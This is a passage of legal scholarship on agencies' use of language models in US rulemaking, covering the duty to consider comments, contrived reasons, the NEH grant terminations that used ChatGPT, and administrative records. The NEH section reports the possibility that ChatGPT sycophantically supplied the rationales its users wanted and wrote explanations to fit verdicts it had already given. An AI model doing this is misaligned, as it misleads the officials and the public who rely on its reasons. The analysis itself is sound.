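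In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "The one who decides must hear." If the brokers' allegations were true, they had not received the hearing that the statute required. Hughes rejected the idea that Congress had given the power to the department as a body, which would have let one official examine the evidence and another, who had not, make the findings. He did allow assistants to take evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, as long as the deciding officer then considered and appraised it. The Secretary's order recited his "careful consideration of the entire record", a statement that a language model can write in any preamble. Hughes did not treat the recital as conclusive, because officials could then satisfy the statute "by mere assertion".

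The 1936 ruling therefore lets the decision-maker delegate the preparation but not the judgment. It supports Ascher and Lewis better than it supports Dooling's claim about writing, because Hughes was concerned with who had considered the evidence, not with who had drafted the order. Its reach is also limited, because Hughes stressed that setting fees after a full hearing resembled the work of a judge, and agencies today adopt most rules after notice and comment, without such a hearing.

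The dispute reached the Supreme Court three more times. Before the last of these, the lower court had let the brokers' lawyers take the Secretary's deposition and question him at trial about how he had reached his conclusions, including how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. In the last decision, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the lower court should not have allowed this, because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence.

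Together, the two decisions require the Secretary to consider the evidence but generally prevent challengers from asking him whether he did. The duty survives the 1941 ruling, but it has less practical effect when nobody can prove a breach. An administrator who signs a model's draft without reading it would have much the same protection as one who signs a staff draft unread.

Another reply is that, in rulemaking, the APA places the duty of consideration on "the agency" and does not name a person. This answers the complaint that the head of the FAA never read the engineer's letter if an FAA engineer read it and passed on what mattered, but not if nobody at the FAA read it. When an administrator signs a staff draft, other people in the agency have normally read the evidence, done the calculations and argued about the result, whereas a model's draft may have been produced without any human deliberation.

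The remaining question is whether a model's processing can count as the agency's own consideration. A decision by the D.C. Circuit (1984), a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, offers some support for saying that it can. The court was reviewing new cost rules from the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated trucking. The commission had hired an outside statistician to check criticisms of its study, and his report helped overcome doubts among its staff. The court treated such consultants as the equivalent of regular staff. An agency could argue that a model doing the same analysis should be treated the same way.

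The analogy is limited because the court was deciding whether the commission had held improper private talks with an outsider, and the commissioners still made the decision themselves. Ascher and Lewis also quote the same court as insisting that when agencies use sophisticated computer methods, responsibility for policy must stay "with the agency rather than the computer". Both rulings are consistent with officials using a language model to help them decide, but neither suggests that an agency has considered a matter when only its software has processed it.

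### What agencies owe to commenters

Public comments test this distinction because the agency must both consider and answer them. The APA expressly requires consideration. It also requires a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, and courts have held that the agency must respond to significant comments in its explanation. A comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that, if correct, could require a change in the rule. The engineer's letter qualifies because it challenges the safety of the 500-flight interval.

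An agency can put a great deal of work into a rule and still lose in court for failing to answer comments. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, describe a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on companies that buy back their own shares. The commission evaluated 183 distinct comments and published a final rule of 209 pages, of which 179 justified the changes and answered comments. In 2023, a federal appeals court still held that the commission had failed to respond to the challengers' comments and to analyse costs and benefits properly. Phillips and Moffa think courts demand far too much from a statement that Congress wanted to be concise. They would let agencies use internal memos and emails to show what they considered at the time. That would do little for an agency that had left the whole task to a model, because its staff would not have discussed the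 comments.

Decisions like this make it tempting to have software answer everything. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that agencies will keep using models for long preambles, and warns that the next administration may have a lot to do with fewer people. But longer preambles may not help much in court. Phillips and Moffa cite Moffa's earlier research, which found no significant link between a preamble's length and a rule's chances of surviving review.

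Aida argues in *Ticking the Boxes* that Congress designed the comment process around the way people think. People improve their ideas by testing them against those who disagree, and they often discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain something. Making officials answer their critics in writing should therefore lead to better rules. Aida imagines that HUD uses DOGE's tool at every stage of a repeal, while a person reviews each draft. The public might receive more detailed and individual replies than usual, even though nobody at HUD may have read even the best comments in full. The replies would no longer be good evidence that officials had engaged with the comments.

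Some scholars doubt that human agencies engage deeply with comments either, because staff grow attached to a proposal they have worked on for so long. Aida responds that people who write out a defence sometimes change their minds, and that an employee ordered to write a rebuttal may develop qualms. She also notes that courts have a test for when a final rule differs so much from the proposal that the agency must invite comments again. Courts would hardly need this test if agencies never changed their proposals. This shows that rules do change after comments, but not how often writing a reply causes the change.

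Aida thinks a rulemaking procedure works only if it suits whoever is developing the rule. While people are still responsible for developing rules, she thinks they need to take a real part in the comment process. But she does not think humans must always be at the centre of rulemaking. If AI eventually becomes better than people at predicting which drugs are too dangerous to sell, she would want the procedure to change, perhaps by adding benchmark tests and expert review of the software's code.

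### Twelve minutes for 100,000 comments

In its slides, DOGE promises that people will "make all the decisions" but plans for little human involvement. Ascher and Lewis interpret the plan as allowing a person 12 minutes to review a deregulatory proposal and 0.01 seconds to review each comment. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 comments would take about 17 minutes.

Both figures may come from a single estimate. According to a slide in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, lawyers spend an average of 10 hours per regulatory section analysing and answering "100,000+ comments" without the software and 0.2 hours with it. Dividing 0.2 hours, or 720 seconds, by 100,000 comments gives 0.0072 seconds each, which rounds to 0.01. FedScoop instead reports that the time spent on comments falls from 36 hours to 2.4. Those are probably totals for the whole rulemaking, since 36 divided by 2.4 is 15, and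 the slide's title advertises 15 times the output.

Nobody could read all the comments in any of these times. At 240 words a minute, a lawyer could read about 14 comments of 200 words each in 12 minutes, or about 20 in 17 minutes. The plan makes sense only if the lawyer reads a summary, and the slides describe it that way. The software groups the comments by argument, the legal team selects the arguments it wants in the final rule, and a draft arrives by email a few minutes later. Even this selection carries a legal risk, because the agency must answer every significant argument, including those its lawyers would prefer to leave out.

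DOGE's estimate of the work without AI is also doubtful. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that it was "wildly incorrect". The department's review often took weeks, even for rules it was trying to finish relatively quickly.

DOGE's slides included no time for staff to read comments. A more realistic plan would include it and still save a lot of time. Organised campaigns can produce thousands of copies of the same message. If 98,000 of the 100,000 comments were copies and software set them aside, staff could read the other 2,000 at a minute each in about 33 hours, or one person's working week. Technical submissions would take longer, but a federal agency could usually manage that.

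### Four ways to use a model on comments

The risk an agency takes depends on what its staff still read and whether they read it before they make up their minds.

Sorting carries the least risk, because staff can still read everything that matters. Ascher and Lewis quote the EPA's assurance that people will supervise its planned AI sorting throughout. The main danger is a misfiled letter, which staff could miss even if they check a random sample. If they read 300 of the 10,000 comments that a model has marked as identical postcards and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. That still allows for almost 100 misfiled letters, possibly including the engineer's. For exact copies, ordinary text-matching software is safer, since it sets aside only messages with the same wording.

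Summarising is riskier because officials may read the summary in place of the comments. This was the main worry in the 1984 trucking case. Trade associations for companies that shipped small packages and faced several hundred million dollars in potential rate increases complained that one bureau had hidden four other offices' criticisms from the commissioners. The D.C. Circuit agreed that commissioners may leave the details of the record to their staff, but it thought commenters had a right to have their comments reach the commissioners, at least in summary, before the final decision. In a passage that Ascher and Lewis quote, the court warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments.

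The challengers lost. The commission had published a notice acknowledging that most comments criticised its study, and its final decision answered each of their concerns. In 1984, those documents were good evidence that people had dealt with the comments. A language model could now write both, so a court that relied on the same evidence could be misled.

A model can skew a summary even if nobody intends it to. "Some commenters raised safety concerns" accurately describes the engineer's letter, but it omits the cracks at 450 flights, which are the reason the FAA might have to change its rule. *AI-Generated Regulation* (Raso, January 2025) found that models showed promise in summarising comments and could help staff overlook fewer of them, but that when models drafted rules, they gave too much weight to how many comments supported a position. Newer models may do better.

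The trucking commissioners also had more than one source of information, because four offices had put their doubts in writing. If an agency relies on one model's summary, an omission may never be corrected. The agency can reduce this risk by linking each point in the summary to the original comments and having staff read the originals behind any point that could change the rule. The brokers' lawyers sought a similar safeguard when the *Morgan* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1938. They argued that subordinates who analyse evidence must present both sides fairly and let the Secretary choose between them.

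An agency that uses a model to draft its replies can fulfil its duty to answer and still breach its duty to consider. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports deregulation, welcomes DOGE's experiment in *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), but asks whether replies that AI drafts and staff later review amount to meaningful consideration.

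The answer should depend largely on whether agency staff reach a conclusion before the model drafts the reply. FAA staff might read the engineer's letter, check the test data, conclude that 500 flights is safe for the alloys airlines actually use, and have the model put that conclusion into words. If the model instead generates the reason for keeping the interval, and a lawyer only skims the result, the FAA will claim in the preamble that "the agency has considered this comment" when nobody has. More importantly, the FAA may never ask whether the engineer is right. A model asked for a reply will usually write one, even when the better response would be to change the rule to 400 flights.

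Telling the model to reject every criticism is the most dangerous use. Aida imagines an agency that instructs it to "rebut and reject all critical comments" instead of asking for a response to each one. To show that the agency has prejudged the matter, a challenger must make a "clear and convincing showing" that an official has "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger who has succeeded, and they note that the Supreme Court has refused to read a general requirement of open-mindedness into the APA. In the 1941 *Morgan* case, the Supreme Court allowed the Secretary to decide the fees again after he had criticised the Court's previous ruling in a letter to a newspaper.

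Ascher and Lewis think AI might change this analysis because opinionated officials can still change their minds, while a model with the wrong instructions may be unable to concede that a comment raises an important point or to pass an idea up to someone senior. The test still fits AI awkwardly, because it concerns officials, and the administrator who signs the rule could be persuaded even if the model could not. The agency could also easily remove the model's limitation by asking it to list the comments that might justify changing the rule as well as to draft the replies.

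The duty to consider comments gives a challenger a better argument. If FAA staff studied the engineer's letter, found it mistaken and then asked a model for a rebuttal, they acted like a manager who asks a junior lawyer to defend a settled position. If they told the model to rebut the comments before anyone had read them, they decided to reject objections without knowing what they were. The wording and date of the instruction could show which happened. Aida proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI in the comment process, and perhaps the specific models and prompts too.

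## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and how a court finds out

An agency can read every comment and still publish a reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Suppose the FAA allows 1,000 flights between inspections because airlines complained about the cost of grounding aircraft, but writes in the preamble that new tests show the longer interval is safe. If the tests are sound, that explanation may well survive review under *State Farm*. US courts therefore also hold agencies to the reasons they gave when they acted, and occasionally reject a reason because it was not the real one.

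### The *Chenery* rule

The rule that an agency must defend an action on its original grounds is named after *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company. While the Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing the plan, the company's managers bought preferred stock that they expected to exchange for shares in the new company. The commission found no fraud, but it refused to let them exchange the stock on the same terms as other investors because it believed court rulings on managers' duties forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court read those rulings differently. The commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations also justified the order, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the commission had not relied on when issuing it. The commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result based on that experience,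 and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

A post hoc rationalization is a reason that an agency offers only after its decision. Courts reject these whether they come from the agency's officials or its lawyers. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ended a program that shielded from deportation many people who had come to the country as children, explaining briefly that it considered the program illegal. Nine months later, a new secretary issued a memo with further policy reasons. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) that the department could elaborate on its original reasons but had to make a new decision to rely on new ones.

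The rule stops judges from upholding a policy for reasons that the responsible agency never adopted. It also gives the public a fixed set of reasons to challenge. But it does not require the original reasons to be sincere.

### *Department of Commerce v. New York*

The Supreme Court dealt with insincere reasons in a case about the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced in 2018 that the census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents and testimony from the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office. His staff had tried to get two other government offices to request it before Ross took the matter up with the attorney general.

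In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could justify adding a citizenship question to the census. The Court still sent the decision back to the agency, because Ross's only stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived". The administration then dropped the question.

The decision is narrow. Roberts wrote that a court may not reject a stated reason just because officials might also have had unstated ones, and he accepted that politics influences policy. If the FAA's administrator relied on the new tests and was also glad to please the airlines, a court should accept the explanation. The explanation is contrived if the tests played no real part in the choice.

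### A tool that can justify any result

Both decisions offer more protection when inventing a reason takes effort. Commerce officials spent months looking for another agency to request the question, and the plaintiffs could later use the officials' emails as evidence. An official can now ask a model to justify 1,000 flights and get a fluent explanation within minutes, without involving anyone else.

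The *Chenery* rule is mainly about timing. It stops government lawyers from offering better reasons for a decision once it is in court, whether they or a model thought of them. It doesn't stop an official who has already made a decision from having a model invent a reason for it the evening before publication. An agency that loses in court can also decide again, as the commission did in 1947, and a model reduces the work of each new attempt.

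Officials can get the result they want even from a neutral question by asking it repeatedly. In the earlier example, when the request leaves the inspection interval open, three in ten of the model's drafts set it at 1,000 flights. If an official runs the request ten times, the chance that at least one draft contains that figure is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The official can keep that draft, delete the others and truthfully report that the model recommended 1,000 flights.

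If officials acted on a reason, it is not contrived just because a model worded it. The case is harder when an administrator signs a flawless model-written preamble without reading it. The administrator has no hidden motive, so *Department of Commerce* does not fit well, but the administrator did not act on the published reasons either. A challenger could argue that an explanation nobody at the agency held is not one of the "genuine justifications for important decisions" that Roberts thought the law requires.

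### How DOGE chose which humanities grants to end

The best evidence of how officials have used a model to supply reasons comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Expert reviewers, staff and an advisory council normally assess its grant applications before the chair decides. In the first three days of April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Scholars' associations and individual grantees sued. In her May 7, 2026 ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the termination process from emails, spreadsheets and depositions.

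Soon after taking office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated their existing grants high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to DEI and related subjects. In March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Neither had worked in government or awarded grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

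Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had rated "N/A". He testified that he was looking for more grants to terminate. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He also told it to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation." Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

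The wording made a "Yes" easy to reach, since almost any work in the humanities relates in some way to culture or identity. The order of the reply also matters, because a model that has to give its verdict first will write an explanation to match it. Unless the version Fox used did some intermediate working before it replied, each explanation could not have influenced the answer and was literally a post hoc rationalization.

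Many of the rationales made little sense. A whaling museum wanted to build a pavilion around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT linked the project to DEI, saying it would "create an inclusive and impactful experience". The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and the rationale was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, ChatGPT summarised the description and added "#DEI" without giving a reason.

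McMahon thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for termination and had supplied them. That is possible, since models tend towards sycophancy, but nobody appears to have tested it. A test could run the same descriptions through the same version of ChatGPT with a prompt that defined DEI and did not ask whether a project related to it "at all". Without such a test, the breadth of the question is at least as good an explanation.

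It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's answers affected which grants were terminated. McMahon found that DOGE had labelled 1,057 grants as DEI and terminated them on that basis alone, and Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. But DOGE also terminated more than 340 grants without the label, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so it would probably have terminated most of the 1,057 whatever ChatGPT had produced.

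### What the acting chair knew

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, received the final spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him how Fox had produced it. He testified that he did not know about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose grants to terminate. When lawyers showed him examples of the rationales, he disagreed with several, including one that he said mischaracterised a grant to digitise books with movable flaps.

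On April 1, 2025, McDonald wrote to Fox that the NEH had no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale itself showed that the project had no DEI component, and added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the NEH's system. McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon did not believe him because the emails from the time contradicted his testimony.

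The version of the letter dated April 1 did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE wrote that each grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that the NEH was redirecting money to the President's agenda, and that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms. The claim about priorities was close to the truth. The claim about compliance looks contrived, since DOGE had not examined whether any recipient had broken its grant's terms. The letters also create a *Chenery* problem, because the government defended the terminations in court partly as a way to eliminate DEI grants, a reason it had left out of the letter.

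The government's lawyers attributed any viewpoint discrimination to ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not identify one case in which Fox disagreed with a DEI rationale and spared the grant. She was deciding a constitutional claim, but the same reasoning should apply to an agency's duty to explain itself, so if the FAA publishes a model's reason as its own, it should have to defend that reason.

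### What the judgment rests on

McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious or whether the letters gave contrived reasons. She declared them unlawful on three other grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used classifications such as race, sex and religion without a legitimate justification. And Congress had given DOGE no authority over the grants.

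She did not decide the APA claims because the Supreme Court had suggested in two emergency orders in 2025 that APA challenges to grant terminations may belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The grantees conceded that the orders appeared to rule out their APA claims in her court. Before the final judgment, in July 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) had granted a preliminary injunction because the grantees were likely to succeed under both the First Amendment and the APA.

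The constitutional defects did not depend on the use of AI. If Fox had asked a team of interns the same question about the same descriptions, the government would still have withdrawn money because of viewpoint. The case is therefore not a precedent against using language models to make decisions, and it sets no standard for the reasons they produce.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, runs to late August and lists no ruling on the appeal. The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. One of the scholars' associations has a separate appeal, filed in August 2025 after McMahon dismissed some of its other claims, according to the Clearinghouse's *American Council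 of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### From 27 documents to 3,700

An earlier ruling, from December 2025, did apply the APA and matters most for the duty of explanation. The government had first filed 27 documents as the administrative record, all from the NEH. They did not show how anyone had chosen the grants and contained nothing about keyword searches or generative AI.

McMahon ruled on December 18 that this was not the whole record. According to the Clearinghouse, she knew that McDonald had stated under oath that DOGE staff helped to identify the grants, yet the government had produced nothing from DOGE. The record also lacked a spreadsheet that the agencies had edited together, and attachments to the emails in which officials approved the terminations. Law & Crime's *'Not optional or negotiable'* quotes her conclusion that "mere record certification", the agency's formal assurance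 that it has filed everything, does not settle whether the record is complete.

Four days later, in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2025), she found that the government had not made a good-faith review of the relevant files. She ordered it to search the files and text messages of every agency and person involved, and to make four officials available for depositions, including Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald. In January 2026, the government handed over about 3,700 more documents. The court got its first account of how DOGE had used ChatGPT from these documents and the depositions, more than nine months after the terminations.

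### Prompts, outputs and discarded drafts

The administrative record covers whatever decision-makers directly or indirectly considered, so a model's output belongs in it if officials relied on that output. McMahon counted the lack of material on "generative AI tools" among the gaps in the government's 27 documents. It should not matter that McDonald knew nothing about ChatGPT, because he received its answers in the spreadsheet and so considered them at least indirectly.

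A prompt can contain the standard the agency applied, which is a reason to include it in the record even though it is an instruction to a tool and not evidence about the subject. A court that saw only the column of rationales would not know that Fox had asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI. The case for including the prompt is weaker if an FAA lawyer only asked a model to shorten a paragraph, because that request did not affect the choice of interval.

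Discarded drafts are the hardest to obtain. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that documents reflecting an agency's internal deliberations are not part of the record unless a challenger shows bad faith or improper behaviour. The agency does not have to list the documents it leaves out. Courts adopted this approach for drafts written by people, which may be tentative or mistaken early on. But an agency could also use it to withhold drafts an official had deleted because they gave intervals other than 1,000 flights. Those drafts would be the best evidence that the official had chosen the interval first.

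An agency could reply that a record containing every output would be useless. One employee can generate hundreds of drafts in a week, most of which nobody reads closely, and a judge would learn little from 40 versions of the same paragraph. A workable rule would include outputs that supplied evidence, classified cases or recommended a result, along with the prompts that produced them, and leave out routine editing. If staff ran the same request several times to get a recommendation, the record should include every run, because a single run gives a false impression of how consistently the model recommended that result. This is an argument about how courts should apply the existing definition. McMahon did not have to decide which outputs belonged in the record, since she could order discovery on the constitutional claims.

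### The deliberative-process privilege

The government can also withhold internal documents under the deliberative-process privilege, which covers advice, recommendations and drafts that officials exchange before a decision. It exists so that officials can speak frankly. The privilege is qualified, so a court can override it.

The government at first withheld or redacted some of the documents it identified in January 2026, claiming privilege, and its log of them had about 400 entries. The parties narrowed the dispute to 96 documents, and in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), McMahon ordered the government to produce them all. Most of that decision concerns the separate privilege for legal advice. In one of the emails the government had tried to protect, the NEH's leaders acknowledged to DOGE that some grants had received no individual analysis.

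She rejected the deliberative-process claims for two reasons. The privilege does not apply when a lawsuit is about the government's intent, because the court then has to examine the deliberations themselves. Some of the documents also involved no deliberation. In one email chain, for example, NEH staff discussed paperwork for two grants almost three weeks after the terminations.

McMahon's first reason will not help every challenger, because not all of them have to prove why officials acted. A grantee who alleges viewpoint discrimination does, but an airline that objects to a 500-flight interval usually does not. McMahon described the claims before her as depending partly on "reasoned decisionmaking". If other courts read that phrase to cover any claim under *State Farm*, the privilege would protect little in ordinary APA cases. They are more likely to limit the exception to claims about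 intent, such as an allegation that the FAA's stated reason was contrived.

The reason for the privilege applies only partly to language models. Officials may give more guarded advice if they expect a judge to read it, but a model's answer does not depend on fear of embarrassment. The case for protecting the prompts is stronger. Courts should want an FAA engineer to ask a model for the weakest points in a proposal, and the engineer might stop asking if the question could later appear in a challenger's brief. An agency will probably argue that it cannot release the output without revealing the prompt. A judge can then read both in private, as McMahon did with disputed documents, and order the release of the parts that show the actual basis of the decision.

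### What a challenger has to show

Under the presumption of regularity, a court begins by assuming that the agency has filed a complete record. To add missing documents, a challenger generally needs concrete grounds for believing that officials considered them, and a suspicion that the agency used AI is not enough.

Discovery lets a challenger go further by questioning officials and searching their files. The leading case is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a plan to build a highway through a park in Memphis. The Supreme Court held that if officials gave formal findings when they acted, a challenger needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning them about their reasoning. Without such findings, questioning them may be the only way to learn why they acted. In the census case, the Court thought the trial judge had ordered discovery too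 soon but accepted the order because documents the government later added to the record justified it.

The humanities grantees had an easier task for two reasons. First, constitutional claims allow more discovery than APA claims do, and McMahon called the case "primarily (though not exclusively)" a First Amendment lawsuit in a September 2025 note quoted by Law & Crime. Second, the government had sent nearly identical letters to everyone and produced no explanation from the time of how it had selected the grants, so the record was too thin to review.

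DOGE could have filled that gap by asking ChatGPT for a page of reasons about each project and attaching it to the letter. The grantees would then have received more than 1,400 individual explanations, and the government could have argued that the court had findings to review and no need to question anyone. The *Overton Park* approach assumes that an agency which explained itself at the time has probably disclosed its reasons. That assumption is weaker when an official can generate the explanation in seconds.

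### If the agency stays silent

A court reviewing an ordinary rule would probably not learn that a model had helped to write it unless the agency disclosed this. To have the record completed, a challenger needs evidence that material was omitted, and the best evidence is usually in the omitted material. The grantees overcame this problem because documents from DOGE, an outside organisation, were obviously missing. The search for those documents also revealed the use of ChatGPT. If an NEH employee had run the same prompt alone and pasted the answers into the agency's own spreadsheet, the grantees would have had much less evidence that the record was incomplete.

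Outsiders have learned about other agencies' use of AI mostly from leaks, freedom of information requests and mistakes such as the false citations in the HHS notices. Such mistakes will become less useful as clues once agencies check citations automatically.

Commenters can ask an agency during the rulemaking whether a model produced its analysis. Asking puts the issue on the record, and a false answer could later support a claim of bad faith. But an agency has to answer only significant comments, and it could argue that who drafted the analysis would not change the rule. A question about the substance is stronger, such as whether the FAA considered the alloy that cracked after 450 flights and who compared the two tests.

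Failing to disclose a model's role does less harm when the published reason is genuine. If FAA engineers chose 500 flights because of the crack tests, a judge can review that choice without knowing that a model drafted the paragraph. The risk is greatest when the agency had already chosen the result, or when nobody at the agency made a choice.

If someone does obtain the files, a decision made with a model can leave better evidence than one made by a person alone. Fox's spreadsheet linked hundreds of grant descriptions to ChatGPT's answers, and he had asked it the same written question each time. If he had read the descriptions himself and marked each one "Yes" or "No", the grantees would have had to rely on his memory of what he meant by DEI. But if he had deleted the conversations and saved a list of grants to terminate instead of the spreadsheet, even a thorough search might not have shown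 how he chose them.

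## Whether an agency must explain the model itself

A complete file of prompts and outputs can show what an official asked a model and what the model produced, but not why it produced that output. The FAA's file might contain a request for an inspection interval and an output of 500 flights, and the only link between them would be a calculation involving billions of internal numbers. Courts have dealt with a similar problem in computer forecasts, which agencies have relied on for decades. Judges expect agencies to explain and defend the mathematical models behind those forecasts.

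### How courts review forecasting models

The fullest statement of this duty is in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), which concerned sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The EPA had required plants burning high-sulfur coal to remove 90% of their potential emissions, but let plants burning low-sulfur coal remove as little as 70%. The Sierra Club wanted all plants to remove 90%. The EPA compared the options using an economic model of the electricity industry, which forecast that national emissions in 1995 would be about 20.6 million tons under either, and that the EPA's variable standard would cost half a billion dollars a year less.

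The forecast that a stricter standard would not reduce emissions depended on the assumption that power companies choose the cheapest option. If pollution controls make new plants more expensive, companies keep older, dirtier plants running longer. The Sierra Club called this a "perverse hypothesis".

The court accepted the model, although it described such models as "at best imperfect and subject to manipulation". It required the EPA to explain its assumptions and methods, answer objections with reasons, and connect the inputs to the results and the results to the policy. The EPA had published its key assumptions for comment. When the Sierra Club disputed its figures for oil prices and nuclear power, the EPA ran the model again with different figures. With both changed, the stricter standard did reduce emissions, but only by 100,000 tons, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion. The court also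 insisted that officials could use a forecast to inform their choice of a standard, but that responsibility for the policy had to stay with the agency "rather than the computer".

In 2005, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration used a model of crash risk to justify longer working hours for truck drivers. Judge Merrick Garland (2007) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the agency had violated the Administrative Procedure Act by giving the public no chance to comment on the model's methodology. The court also faulted the agency for not explaining critical elements of that methodology (FindLaw, *Owner-Operator Indep. Drivers Ass'n, Inc. v. Fed. Motor Carrier Safety Admin*, 2007).

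Even a clearly explained model has to work for the problem at hand. In 1986, another federal appeals court held that the EPA had acted arbitrarily by relying on a model to forecast how sulfur dioxide would spread from two plants beside Lake Erie. The EPA had not validated the model for those plants.

### *Portland Cement* and the duty to disclose

Commenters cannot criticise a technical analysis they have not seen. In 1971, the EPA limited the dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material, relying partly on tests at existing plants. Manufacturers did not get the details of the tests until about four months after the EPA had issued the final rule. An engineer then calculated that one test, which the EPA had reported as 0.202 pounds, had produced about 0.404, which was over the limit. The EPA did not respond. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C.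 Circuit sent the matter back to the EPA and objected to rules based on data "known only to the agency".

Courts have since extended the doctrine. Crews explains in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI* that the doctrine now requires agencies to disclose in advance any "critical factual material" they rely on, such as staff reports and technical studies.

Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, uses both lines of cases to argue that agencies should disclose their use of AI. His organisation sent the Office of Personnel Management questions about a proposed rule on federal employees. It asked whether the office had used AI and, if so, which product, how it had bought the product, what data the developer had trained it on, what prompts staff had used, what output they received, and how they had checked it. Ascher concedes that the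 APA may not require disclosure of every use, but he argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a commenter who calls for disclosure.

People can also request a model under freedom of information law. Two environmental groups asked the EPA for the current version of OMEGA, a program that forecasts how carmakers will respond to emissions standards. In an opinion by Judge Gerard Lynch (2020), the Second Circuit reversed a ruling that had let the EPA withhold the core of the program as deliberative material. The EPA had a copy of OMEGA to release, but an agency that pays for access to a commercial language model usually doesn't have a copy of the model.

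### Forecast, word processor or adviser?

Whether these duties apply to a language model depends on how the agency uses its output. An agency that publishes a forecast offers the numbers as evidence, so it has to defend the model that produced them. It doesn't have to explain its word processor, which supplies no evidence. An agency can use a language model to supply evidence or only to write text.

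Suppose FAA engineers study the crack tests and choose an inspection interval of 500 flights, and a language model turns their notes into paragraphs. A court can review the tests and the engineers' reasons without knowing how the model picks words. But if the engineers ask the model to forecast how many cracked parts airlines would miss at that interval, and publish the answer, *Sierra Club* would require the FAA to explain the forecast. That would be difficult because a language model's internal numbers include no labelled figure for how fast cracks grow. The EPA, by contrast, could list its assumptions about oil prices and utilities, change one and run its model again. The FAA can avoid this problem by having the language model write an ordinary program that calculates crack growth, and then publishing the program. Engineers can check and defend the program's assumptions even if a model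 wrote the code.

The harder case is a model that reads the tests and recommends an interval, because it is then acting as an adviser. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* compares models to junior employees whose work managers must check. At an event described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a speaker named Berkovitz noted that commissioners' discussions with staff typically stay out of the administrative record, and asked whether the commissioners' AI queries would have to be included.

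Officials' conversations with an adviser can stay private because the officials then give their own reasons for the decision, and a court reviews those. Keeping a model's workings private should also depend on officials giving their own reasons. A court could ignore the model's recommendation and ask whether the remaining evidence and reasons support 500 flights. If they do, the FAA should not have to explain how the model works, although the recommendation may still belong in the record. Otherwise, the FAA is relying on the recommendation as evidence and has to defend it.

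This approach assumes that staff can check the recommendation. *Some First Principles* argues against letting an agency use a model where checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but a claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent is much harder to check.

### Three hypothetical rules

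*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines the problem using three hypothetical rules. It covers machine learning in general, meaning programs that find patterns in data without following rules a programmer wrote. Most of its examples are predictive models rather than programs that write text.

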